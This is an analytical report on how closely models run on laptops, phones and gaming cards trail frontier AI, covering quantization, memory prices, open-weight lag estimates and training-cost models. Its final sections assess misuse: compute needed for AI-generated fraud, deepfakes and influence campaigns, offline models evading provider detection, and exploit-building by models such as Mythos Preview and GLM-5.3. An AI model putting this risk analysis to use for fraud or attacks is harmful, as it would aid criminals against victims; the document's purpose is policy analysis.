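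Other 2026 studies mostly find small losses at 4 bits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit coding agents on Python problems and found no statistically significant drop in any of eight comparisons, although the quantized models sometimes solved problems differently. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version took up about 6.5 GB and was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision. With a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at low precision is therefore usually better than a smaller one at high precision.

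Abkin and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization can make an agent use more energy per task, which accuracy scores don't measure. They ran 4-bit and 8-bit agents on 29 coding and data tasks and measured electricity use. The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token. On some tasks, however, they wrote badly formed tool calls, repeated tests that had already passed, or gave wrong answers, and so needed many more tokens to finish. On those tasks they used a median of 66% more energy per completed task, and 3.5 times as much in the worst case. On a personal device, the user would notice a longer wait and shorter battery life. Abkin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 10–15% on simulated science experiments and text games, so near-lossless results on coding may not carry over to every kind of agent.

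### Why some weights get more bits

An error in some parts of a model does much more damage than the same error elsewhere. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's open models, estimated how much each part contributes to the damage from storing a model in 4-bit form. The output layer, which scores every possible next token, accounted for nearly half. The layers that carry information between tokens contributed the next most. The experts, which hold most of the weights, were comparatively robust. An engineer can therefore store the experts in very few bits and use a small part of the memory saved to keep the sensitive parts precise.

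Kim applied the same idea within the output layer. Only about 13% of the model's 248,320 tokens appeared in its own writing during the recorded agent sessions, so Kim gave more bits to the rows for likely tokens. Rows for rare tokens still needed at least 2 bits, because cutting them to 1 bit worsened results on multilingual text. Among a model's experts, those that changed little during training hold rare but critical features and need higher precision than the others, according to *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

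Careful allocation still has limits. *Q-Strata* (Lee, Chu and Song, 2026) searched for the best way to spread bits across the experts of Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. The model's accuracy fell from 81% at 16 bits to 72% at an average of 2.25 bits, 64% at 2 bits and 53% at 1.75 bits, so each further quarter-bit cut reduced accuracy by more than the one before. Kim's tuning moves the point where serious losses begin but doesn't remove it, as Kim's own 2-bit file shows.

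### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of the model's many groups of weights, called experts. Developers therefore quote two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Lee and colleagues point out that the machine still has to store every expert, so the memory a model needs depends on the total, while its speed depends on the active number.

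DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. At 4 bits it would need 142 GB, too much for a laptop with 128 GB. A programmer known as antirez published a version that stores the routed experts at about 2 bits and the precision-sensitive parts, including the output layer, at 8 bits. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, that file takes 80.8 GB, which leaves about 47 GB for the operating system and the conversation. The file averages 2.3 bits per weight, so only about one weight in twenty can be stored at 8 bits.

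The maximum speed depends on the precision of the weights each token uses. If all 13 billion active weights were at 2 bits, the M5 Max would read 3.25 GB per token and could reach about 190 tokens a second. If they were all at 8 bits, it could reach 47. The true limit is between the two. A dense model with the same 80.8 GB file could reach fewer than 8 tokens a second.

This design has greatly expanded what laptops can do. The same post reports that on Apple's previous top laptop chip, a dense model with 70 billion parameters ran at 8–12 tokens a second, while gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model with 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active, ran at 40–60. Laptops with a lot of shared memory benefit most from such models. A gaming card has higher bandwidth but at most 32 GB of memory, so most large mixture-of-experts models do not fit on it.

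The 80.8 GB file may not perform as well as the original, however. The benchmark scores in the post come from full-precision versions running on servers. By its estimate, 4-bit versions of dense models score 1–3 points lower, and the 2-bit mix loses slightly more. Kim's findings on older low-bit files suggest that the loss on long agent tasks could be considerably larger.

The largest open-weight models are too big for personal devices even when compressed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 2 bits per parameter, it would need 700 GB. Its capabilities can reach personal devices only through smaller models.

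### More reasoning for less stored knowledge

A small model trained to reason can partly make up for its size by doing more work on each answer, checking its steps and trying again when something fails. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the compute used for inference, until they approach the maximum. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the compute again. As a result, a reasoning model can cost little per token but a lot per answer.

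Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with reasoning training, scored within one point of DeepSeek V4 Flash on an index of many benchmarks, even though it has less than a tenth as many total parameters. A model of this kind can work out a proof or debug a program because the problem contains most of the information it needs. It cannot work out an obscure fact that is missing from its weights, which fits the weak GPQA scores of the smallest models distilled from R1. If the device is online, a web search can supply some of the missing facts.

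The table gives the upper limit on the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model on four machines, and how long each would need to solve a problem that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The bandwidth figures other than Apple's are approximate.

| Device | Bandwidth | File that fits | Speed limit | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 16 GB | 70 GB/s | 8.4 GB (2.5 bits) | 8 tokens/s | 40 minutes |
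| Laptop with 16 GB | 150 GB/s | 10.1 GB (3 bits) | 15 tokens/s | 22 minutes |
| M5 Max laptop with 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 13.5 GB (4 bits) | 45 tokens/s | 7 minutes |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB/s | 13.5 GB (4 bits) | 130 tokens/s | 2½ minutes |

The real times would be longer. Kim measured 89 tokens a second for the 3-bit file on a workstation card with about the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090, which is roughly half the theoretical limit of 178. A phone would also get hot and slow down long before it finished. Waiting matters less when the work isn't urgent. An M5 Max laptop running overnight for eight hours at half its theoretical limit would produce more than 600,000 tokens.

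### The price of memory in late 2026

All of these techniques reduce the memory a given capability needs, but in 2026 memory prices rose too fast for them to offset. A basic memory chip for laptops cost $27.50 in October, more than double its price a year earlier and its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Three companies make almost all advanced memory, and they have prioritised data centres over personal computers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in a year while shipments grew only about 4%. That implies the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, though the average includes the expensive memory that data centres buy.

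Kim's 3-bit file is about a third smaller than an ordinary 4-bit file of the same model. If the price of laptop memory doubled over the same period, the memory to hold the 3-bit file would still cost about a third more than the memory for the 4-bit file did before.

Buyers responded by buying fewer PCs, and shipments fell 20% in 12 months (Hale, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, published in October). The research firm TrendForce expected PC memory prices to rise another 13–18% in the last quarter of the year, even as laptop shipments fell a further 9% (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses*). The machines best suited to large models became very expensive, with Apple's new MacBook Pro costing up to $15,000 (James, 2026, *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K*).

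Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, saw little prospect of relief for graphics cards either. An entry-level 8 GB card can hold a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but the 27-billion-parameter model needs a larger card or severe compression.

TechRadar's *Are you ready for the RAM crisis to last another 3 years?* (2026) reports a forecast that the memory shortage will last at least three more years. Meanwhile, high memory prices mainly slow the spread of capability to people who need a new machine. Anyone who already owns a laptop with 16 GB of memory can download each better or smaller model as it appears, at no extra cost.

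## How far behind are personal devices, and how fast would they catch up?

Researchers measure how far personal devices lag by testing the best model that fits on one and finding when a frontier model first matched its score.

### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four measures: GPQA, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro, an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, about the same as the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

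The same data allow a rough estimate for phones. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a newer version of R1, that takes up about 5 GB at 4 bits. It scored 61% on GPQA, close to the 60% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier. The small model led 42 to 33 on the Artificial Analysis index, probably because it reasons step by step before answering and the older model did not.

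A similar estimate for early 2026 gives a lag of about ten months for a gaming card. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that fits on a 32 GB card, scored 144.9 in February 2026. The frontier had passed that level in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3. The score is uncertain by several points, so the true lag could be from about 3 to 14 months. For the largest laptops, the lag was between seven and eight months, based on gpt-oss-120B's score of 140.8 in August 2025 and the date o1 passed that score.

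### Why an index score is not a ratio

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that ran at at least five tokens a second on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout, so nearly all the improvement came from the models.

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
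| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 is a mistake in the series, since Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and still fit on the laptop.

The post describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a 4.7-fold gain, or "a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months". But the index is an average of scores on chosen tests, and a different choice of tests would give a different ratio. Artificial Analysis changed the tests twice during the period. On an older version, gpt-oss-20B scored 49, while the larger gpt-oss-120B scores only 33 on the newer one because the newer tests are harder.

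The doubling claim also fails on its own terms. A score of 47 that doubled every 10.7 months would reach about 102 by May 2027, on a scale that ends at 100. (The post forecasts roughly 75, which does not follow from its own doubling time.)

An index can still show which of two models is better and when a given score first appeared. Differences in ECI points can also be roughly converted into time, because the frontier has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But a model that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125.

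### Large open-weight models

Open-weight models too large for a home computer are closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best ones had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

Such figures are sensitive to small differences in score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old, had scored only 1.6 points less. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so its lag could easily be eight months rather than five.

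*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest general measurement, using another Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so there is no clear trend. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

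Extrapolation has worked badly here. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day. Dborin also calculated the average gap over 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat at just under five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) could lead readers to make the same mistake. It fits METR's data on task length and finds that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, but that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in under a year, but none of the other measurements suggests this.

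Lags in particular skills tend to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability with 70 narrow tasks and a set of cyber ranges. Each narrow task needs a particular skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. The ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, and one of them has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched four-month-old closed models on the narrow tasks but only matched one that was almost seven months old on the ranges. The lag in 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

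AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and no human defenders are there to notice an attack. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap was roughly unchanged. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June.

Two other measurements of hacking ability fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports one, a version of the ECI built only from cybersecurity tests. The Decoder describes the other, a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

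| Ability | Source | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking | The Decoder | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
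| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Two months before its release, closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and a stall would end such jumps.

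None of the lags in the table applies to personal devices, because the largest open-weight models do not fit on them. These models are also growing much faster than home hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needed about 200 GB of memory in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 about 340 GB in early 2025 and Kimi K3 1,400 GB in July 2026.

Smaller models have nevertheless kept up well with large ones. In February 2026, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 Flash scored only 1.2 ECI points below the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 Plus. This gap equals about one month of frontier progress and is well within the uncertainty of the scores. A user who cannot run the largest open-weight models at home may therefore lose less capability than the difference in size suggests.

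### Benchmark tuning

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can train on thousands of problems of the same type or pick whichever version of a model scores best. Small models are especially prone to this because, with few weights, they gain most on a test when their training concentrates on the tested skills and neglects others. Epoch AI gave this warning with its gaming-card figure and thought the real-world lag might be somewhat longer.

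A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks gives some idea of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It measured the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of score thresholds, mostly 5 percentage points apart. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

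Testing may account for part of that difference. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores. Closed-model companies have also had access to some of the supposedly private questions. But if home models benefit from tuning to a similar degree, a gaming card that looks 6 to 12 months behind is one to two years behind.

Old benchmarks also distort the comparison, because once every good model scores near the maximum, the gap seems to vanish even if one model is much stronger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore uses a different set of tests for each generation of models and scores every model relative to the best of its time.

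### How fast models shrink

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the US think tank RAND, measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score falls. Puri averaged the results on six tests for each of more than 5,000 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date and target score, Puri then found the 25th-percentile size among models that had reached the target, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller. For a target of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell significantly for the other targets, from 30% to 50%.

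The leaderboard's best model averaged only 52%, so the result describes models far below the 2026 frontier. The percentile also depends on what people upload, and many new small hobby models would lower it even if the best small models had not improved. But Puri compared all the models at 16 bits per weight, so the tenfold fall comes entirely from needing fewer weights, and quantization reduces the memory further.

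Individual cases suggest that the model size needed for a given score shrinks on the order of tenfold a year. In August 2025 a laptop needed 63 GB to run gpt-oss-120B, which scores 33 on the Artificial Analysis index. By April 2026 Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 with a 15 GB file, so the memory needed to score at least 33 was falling about 7.5-fold a year. An older pair of models gives a much higher rate. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out, Google's Gemma 2 27B slightly outscored it on GPQA with about one sixty-seventh of the parameters, if Epoch AI's estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is right.

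### Training on a small budget

An individual could also try to train a near-frontier model instead of downloading one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled how a developer with a small fixed budget would compare with one whose budget keeps growing. They start from a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

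L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is effective training compute, and L₀ = 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. With A = 1,070 and α = 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above L₀.

In their model, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, so the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows by g = 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.92 a year. The large developer also increases its spending by a factor of i = 3.57 a year. If both start at the same compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is:

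gap(t) = A × [(gᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − ((g × i)ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)]

At first the large developer's extra spending widens the gap. Later both models are so close to L₀ that extra compute hardly matters, and the gap narrows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(g × i) ÷ ln g] ÷ (α × ln i) ≈ 3.3 years

The next table applies the formula to two developers who both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the paper's price. The last column gives the age of the frontier model that the small developer can match.

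| Years | Large developer's budget | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

After ten years the large developer spends about 340,000 times as much but has an advantage in loss of only 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues put the difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3 at 0.8. They conclude that money alone will not protect a company's lead in the long run.

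Measured in time, though, the small developer falls further behind every year, so whether it is catching up depends on whether a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues offer one way to judge this, which is to calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to see to know, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a sentence or two is still enough.

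The peak date is also uncertain. An older estimate of the exponent, α = 0.057, moves the peak from 3.3 years to about 9, which the paper rounds to 10. The years are counted from when the small budget was enough to train a frontier model, which for $1,000 was around 2017.

### Catching up by training during a stall

Gundlach and colleagues do not model a frozen frontier, but their growth rates allow a rough calculation. With frozen capability, a small developer has a fixed target. If training the frontier model took R times as much effective compute as the small developer can afford, the time to catch up is:

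T = ln R ÷ ln g

The table assumes a frontier training run that costs $1 billion. The first column of results uses the paper's growth rate. The second assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of 2.8-fold. The third assumes a 16-fold improvement. Estimates of the compute used to train models between 2023 and 2025 suggest that this rate could be possible for followers, who can copy methods and distil from stronger models. Those estimates vary greatly between capability levels, so the third column is the least reliable.

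| Small developer's budget | R | g = 3.9 | g = 8.4 | g = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 3.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 6.7 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.1 years | 6.5 years | 4.4 years |

At g = 3.9, a developer who aims for a tenth of the frontier's effective compute would finish 1.7 years sooner than one who aims to match the frontier. If chips stopped getting cheaper, g would fall to 2.8 and the $100,000 developer would need 9 years instead of 6.7.

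This calculation uses only the ratio R, the growth rate g and the assumption that the same effective compute produces the same capability for everyone. It doesn't use the loss formula. The assumption would fail if the leading companies kept their best algorithms secret or had data that nobody else could get.

Frozen spending leads to a different result. Both developers then gain effective compute at the same rate, so the large one keeps its 10,000-fold advantage indefinitely. The gap in loss still shrinks, because both approach L₀, and it halves every

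ln 2 ÷ (α × ln g) ≈ 3.3 years

(The match with the 3.3 years to the peak is a coincidence.) But the small developer always stays 6.7 years behind the frontier. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, as it roughly has so far, the gap in capability doesn't close either. Frozen spending lets the small developer catch up gradually only if loss is the better measure.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a similar case, in which investment growth slows or stops after five years, and found little difference in the gap in loss. With their parameters, the gap after ten years would be about 0.06 instead of 0.09.

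### Catching up by downloading

Most people will never train a model, so for them catching up only requires that a good enough model fit in their device's memory. A trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, about 16 times the memory of a 32 GB card. If the size needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, an equally capable model would fit on the card in about 14 months (log₁₀(500 ÷ 32) ≈ 1.2 years).

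The next table repeats the calculation for other devices, for a model as large as Kimi K3, and for a much slower rate of shrinkage. All figures are in months.

| Device memory | 1 trillion parameters, tenfold a year | 1 trillion, threefold a year | 2.8 trillion, tenfold a year | 2.8 trillion, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB (largest laptops) | 7 | 15 | 12 | 26 |
| 32 GB (best gaming card) | 14 | 30 | 20 | 41 |
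| 16 GB (good laptop or phone) | 18 | 38 | 23 | 49 |
| 8 GB (cheap laptop or phone) | 22 | 45 | 27 | 56 |

These figures assume that the model can use all of the device's memory. If the operating system and the conversation take half of it, the wait grows by about four months at the tenfold rate and by about eight at the threefold rate.

A simpler forecast, based on the measured lags, is that models on a gaming card would catch up in about ten months if small models keep improving at the same pace. Allowing for benchmark tuning, one to two years is more likely. This agrees fairly well with the 14 to 30 months in the table, although the two methods use different data.

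Training takes much longer than downloading partly because training a model means making up a 10,000-fold or even million-fold difference in compute, while downloading one means making up only a 16-fold difference in memory.

Second, reducing the cost of running models brings larger gains than reducing the cost of training them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they considered. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the standard recipe for training, developers increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Someone who can run a model ten times larger benefits from a hundred times as much training compute without paying for it.

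Gundlach and colleagues checked their model against data from Artificial Analysis. The best AI models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models overall, as their model of inference predicts. The evidence on training was inconclusive. They had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute, and by that measure the gap looked constant or even growing.

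According to Epoch AI, training data per parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times as much as the Chinchilla recipe recommends. The extra data is one reason small models have become so good. But each further increase in data helps a model of fixed size less, so the tenfold yearly shrinkage may not last several more years, especially for factual knowledge.

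A stall could also slow the shrinkage. Small models improve partly because their teacher models do, and a stalled frontier would provide no better teachers. But small models would still have much left to learn from the existing ones.

### Where the loss model may fail

The case for convergence in *Meek Models* depends on loss being a good measure of ability. Gundlach and colleagues themselves doubt that this holds for reinforcement learning. Their formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning can teach it skills that the text doesn't contain. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that its GLM-5.3 model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which developers apply reinforcement learning. A formula for the compute used in ordinary training would therefore have predicted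 no improvement.

This could either narrow or widen the gap for personal devices. Z.ai made a better open-weight model without an expensive new base model, so smaller developers can use these methods too. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed companies may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their many users, which developers of downloadable models do not receive.

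Small differences in ability also matter more on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues model a multi-step task by multiplying the chances of success at each step, and find that large developers keep their advantage for longer as the number of steps grows. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time would score almost the same on a benchmark of single questions, but the first would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second only 0.6% of the time.

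Gundlach and colleagues' other doubt concerns contests, where a slightly stronger player can win most of the time by finding situations the opponent handles badly. They cite research on board games in which a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might keep extending its lead, and other work in which the lead shrinks as both players approach perfect play. Hacking resembles such a contest, since an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. If frontier capability froze, a home model could eventually match the model a large company uses, but the company could still run thousands of copies to search for weaknesses.

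## What harm could someone do with such a device?

A company would still have an advantage over someone running the same model on a home computer, because it could run thousands of agents at once, connect them to good tools and private data, and restart the ones that fail. The home user could run only one agent, or a few slow ones.

AISI's hacking tests give an idea of how much longer such work would take on a laptop than in a data centre. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Nearly all of those were tokens the model read, mostly its own earlier work. An attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, and Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written, so the model can't have written more than 3.4 million. An M5 Max laptop running a 27-billion-parameter model at half its theoretical speed would need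 about 42 hours to write that many. AISI made ten attempts with each model. A data centre can run all ten at once, while the laptop would take more than two weeks.

### Non-model gains

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gain" for an improvement in capability that doesn't come from training the underlying model. The home user lacks these gains. The paper argues that testing a model before release cannot reveal everything people will later do with it, but its three main categories of gain also explain why one person can do much more than another with the same weights.

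Inference gain is the improvement from using more compute while the model runs, either by letting it reason for longer or by making many attempts. This partly helps the home user. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a phone, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. However, tokens are the scarcest resource on a personal device, while a company running the same model can always buy more.

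Systems gain comes from the scaffold people build around a model, such as tools, carefully written instructions and programs that coordinate several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Home users are at the smallest disadvantage here, because a scaffold costs little compared with training a model and anyone can copy it once its design is public. But complex scaffolds help strong models more than weak ones, so a near-frontier model would gain less from the same scaffold than a frontier model would.

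Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that few people have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They mainly have governments in mind, but criminals have their own assets, including stolen passwords, established fake accounts and people willing to move money, none of which a better model on a laptop supplies.

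### Fraud, deepfakes and influence operations

Puri estimated how much hardware four kinds of digital crime would need if AI models produced the content. To keep the scale realistic, Puri based each estimate on a real case and broke it down into the texts, images or sounds that someone had to make. The last column of the table converts Puri's most demanding assumptions into a speed.

| Real case | What the models had to produce | Time allowed | Speed in the heaviest case |
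|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, two images | 15–30 days | 10 tokens/s |
| Network of automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | 8 tokens/s |
| DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from ordinary photos, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days | one image every 29 seconds |
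| Phone fraud with a cloned voice, 2023 | Transcribe 2–10 seconds of speech, write a reply of 10–30 tokens and speak it | 1–2 seconds | 30 tokens/s, plus the audio |

Puri ran popular open models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and recorded how much processing and memory traffic each text, image or audio clip required. The models included Mistral 7B for text, Stable Diffusion XL for images, and speech models from Meta and OpenAI. The demand of a whole campaign then follows from a simple formula:

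C = (W_images + W_speech + W_transcription + W_text) ÷ T

Each W is the total work of one type, T is the time allowed, and C is the speed the hardware must sustain. Puri calculated C separately for processing power and memory bandwidth.

Nobody knows exactly how many emails an attacker would send or how large a model they would choose, so Puri ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table and with text models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then widened the range covering the middle 95% of the results. He multiplied the upper end by ten to cover work the simulation leaves out, such as researching victims or reasoning at length, and divided the lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software.

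A single V100, or a single Apple M2 Ultra (a desktop chip from 2023), can cover a large part of the final range for each of the four campaigns. Ten V100s would exceed the upper end of all four ranges, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

The token speeds in the table lead to the same conclusion. An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory could run an 8-billion-parameter model at up to about 30 tokens a second, and half that speed would be enough for the emails or the posts. The phone call is more demanding, because the reply has to arrive within a second or two.

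The hardware is sufficient only if a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters does the work well enough, which Puri admits is not fully proved. This assumption is safest for images and sound. People shown fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters recognised them as fake about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another experiment found a similar rate for artificial speech, including clips from a model with under 10 million parameters. For text, Puri cites a study in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

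The evidence is weaker for fraud that takes more than one message. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, but Claude 3.5 is a large closed model. Puri connects the result to small models by noting that several with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Those votes measure which answers people prefer in ordinary chats, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can keep a false identity consistent over weeks of conversation.

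These cases suggest that a lack of AI was not holding the criminals back. Fraudsters took more than $46 million from Ubiquiti in 2015, years before any model could write a convincing email. Puri's simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the company's email accounts, which was probably the hard part. The Brexit network needed 13,000 accounts to publish its 65,000 posts. Puri says the network is thought to have influenced the referendum, but the number of posts is not evidence that anyone changed their vote. In both cases, the attackers' assets and the victims' defences set the limits. The attackers needed access to accounts, a way to move the money, and readers who trusted the sender.

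A capable model at home would still help fraudsters, mainly by saving labour. Someone who now needs a team to keep up conversations with many victims could do it alone, even in languages they don't speak. A hosted model can already do this, so the device mainly removes the risk that a provider notices. Puri expects that risk to push criminals towards offline models, since OpenAI has closed accounts that hackers were using.

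Fake nude images are different because technical ability was the limit. DeepNude was a variant of a lightweight image model that ran on ordinary hardware. Users downloaded it over 95,000 times in the first week, and copies stayed online after its removal. Anyone who had a photo of the victim and was willing to break the law could then make such images. The spread of these tools has already done most of its damage, and a stall in general AI capability would neither prevent this harm nor increase it much. Better small models may still make fake video as easy to produce as fake pictures.

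### Cyberattacks

An exploit is a program or web page that takes advantage of a flaw in software. In the past, only experts could write one for a well-protected product. Anthropic says a shortage of experts historically limited this step of hacking more than any other, although other steps also take time and money. Its Claude Mythos Preview model built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help.

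Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Five months after announcing it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai had released an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In 410 attempts, that model, GLM-5.3, built 50 exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

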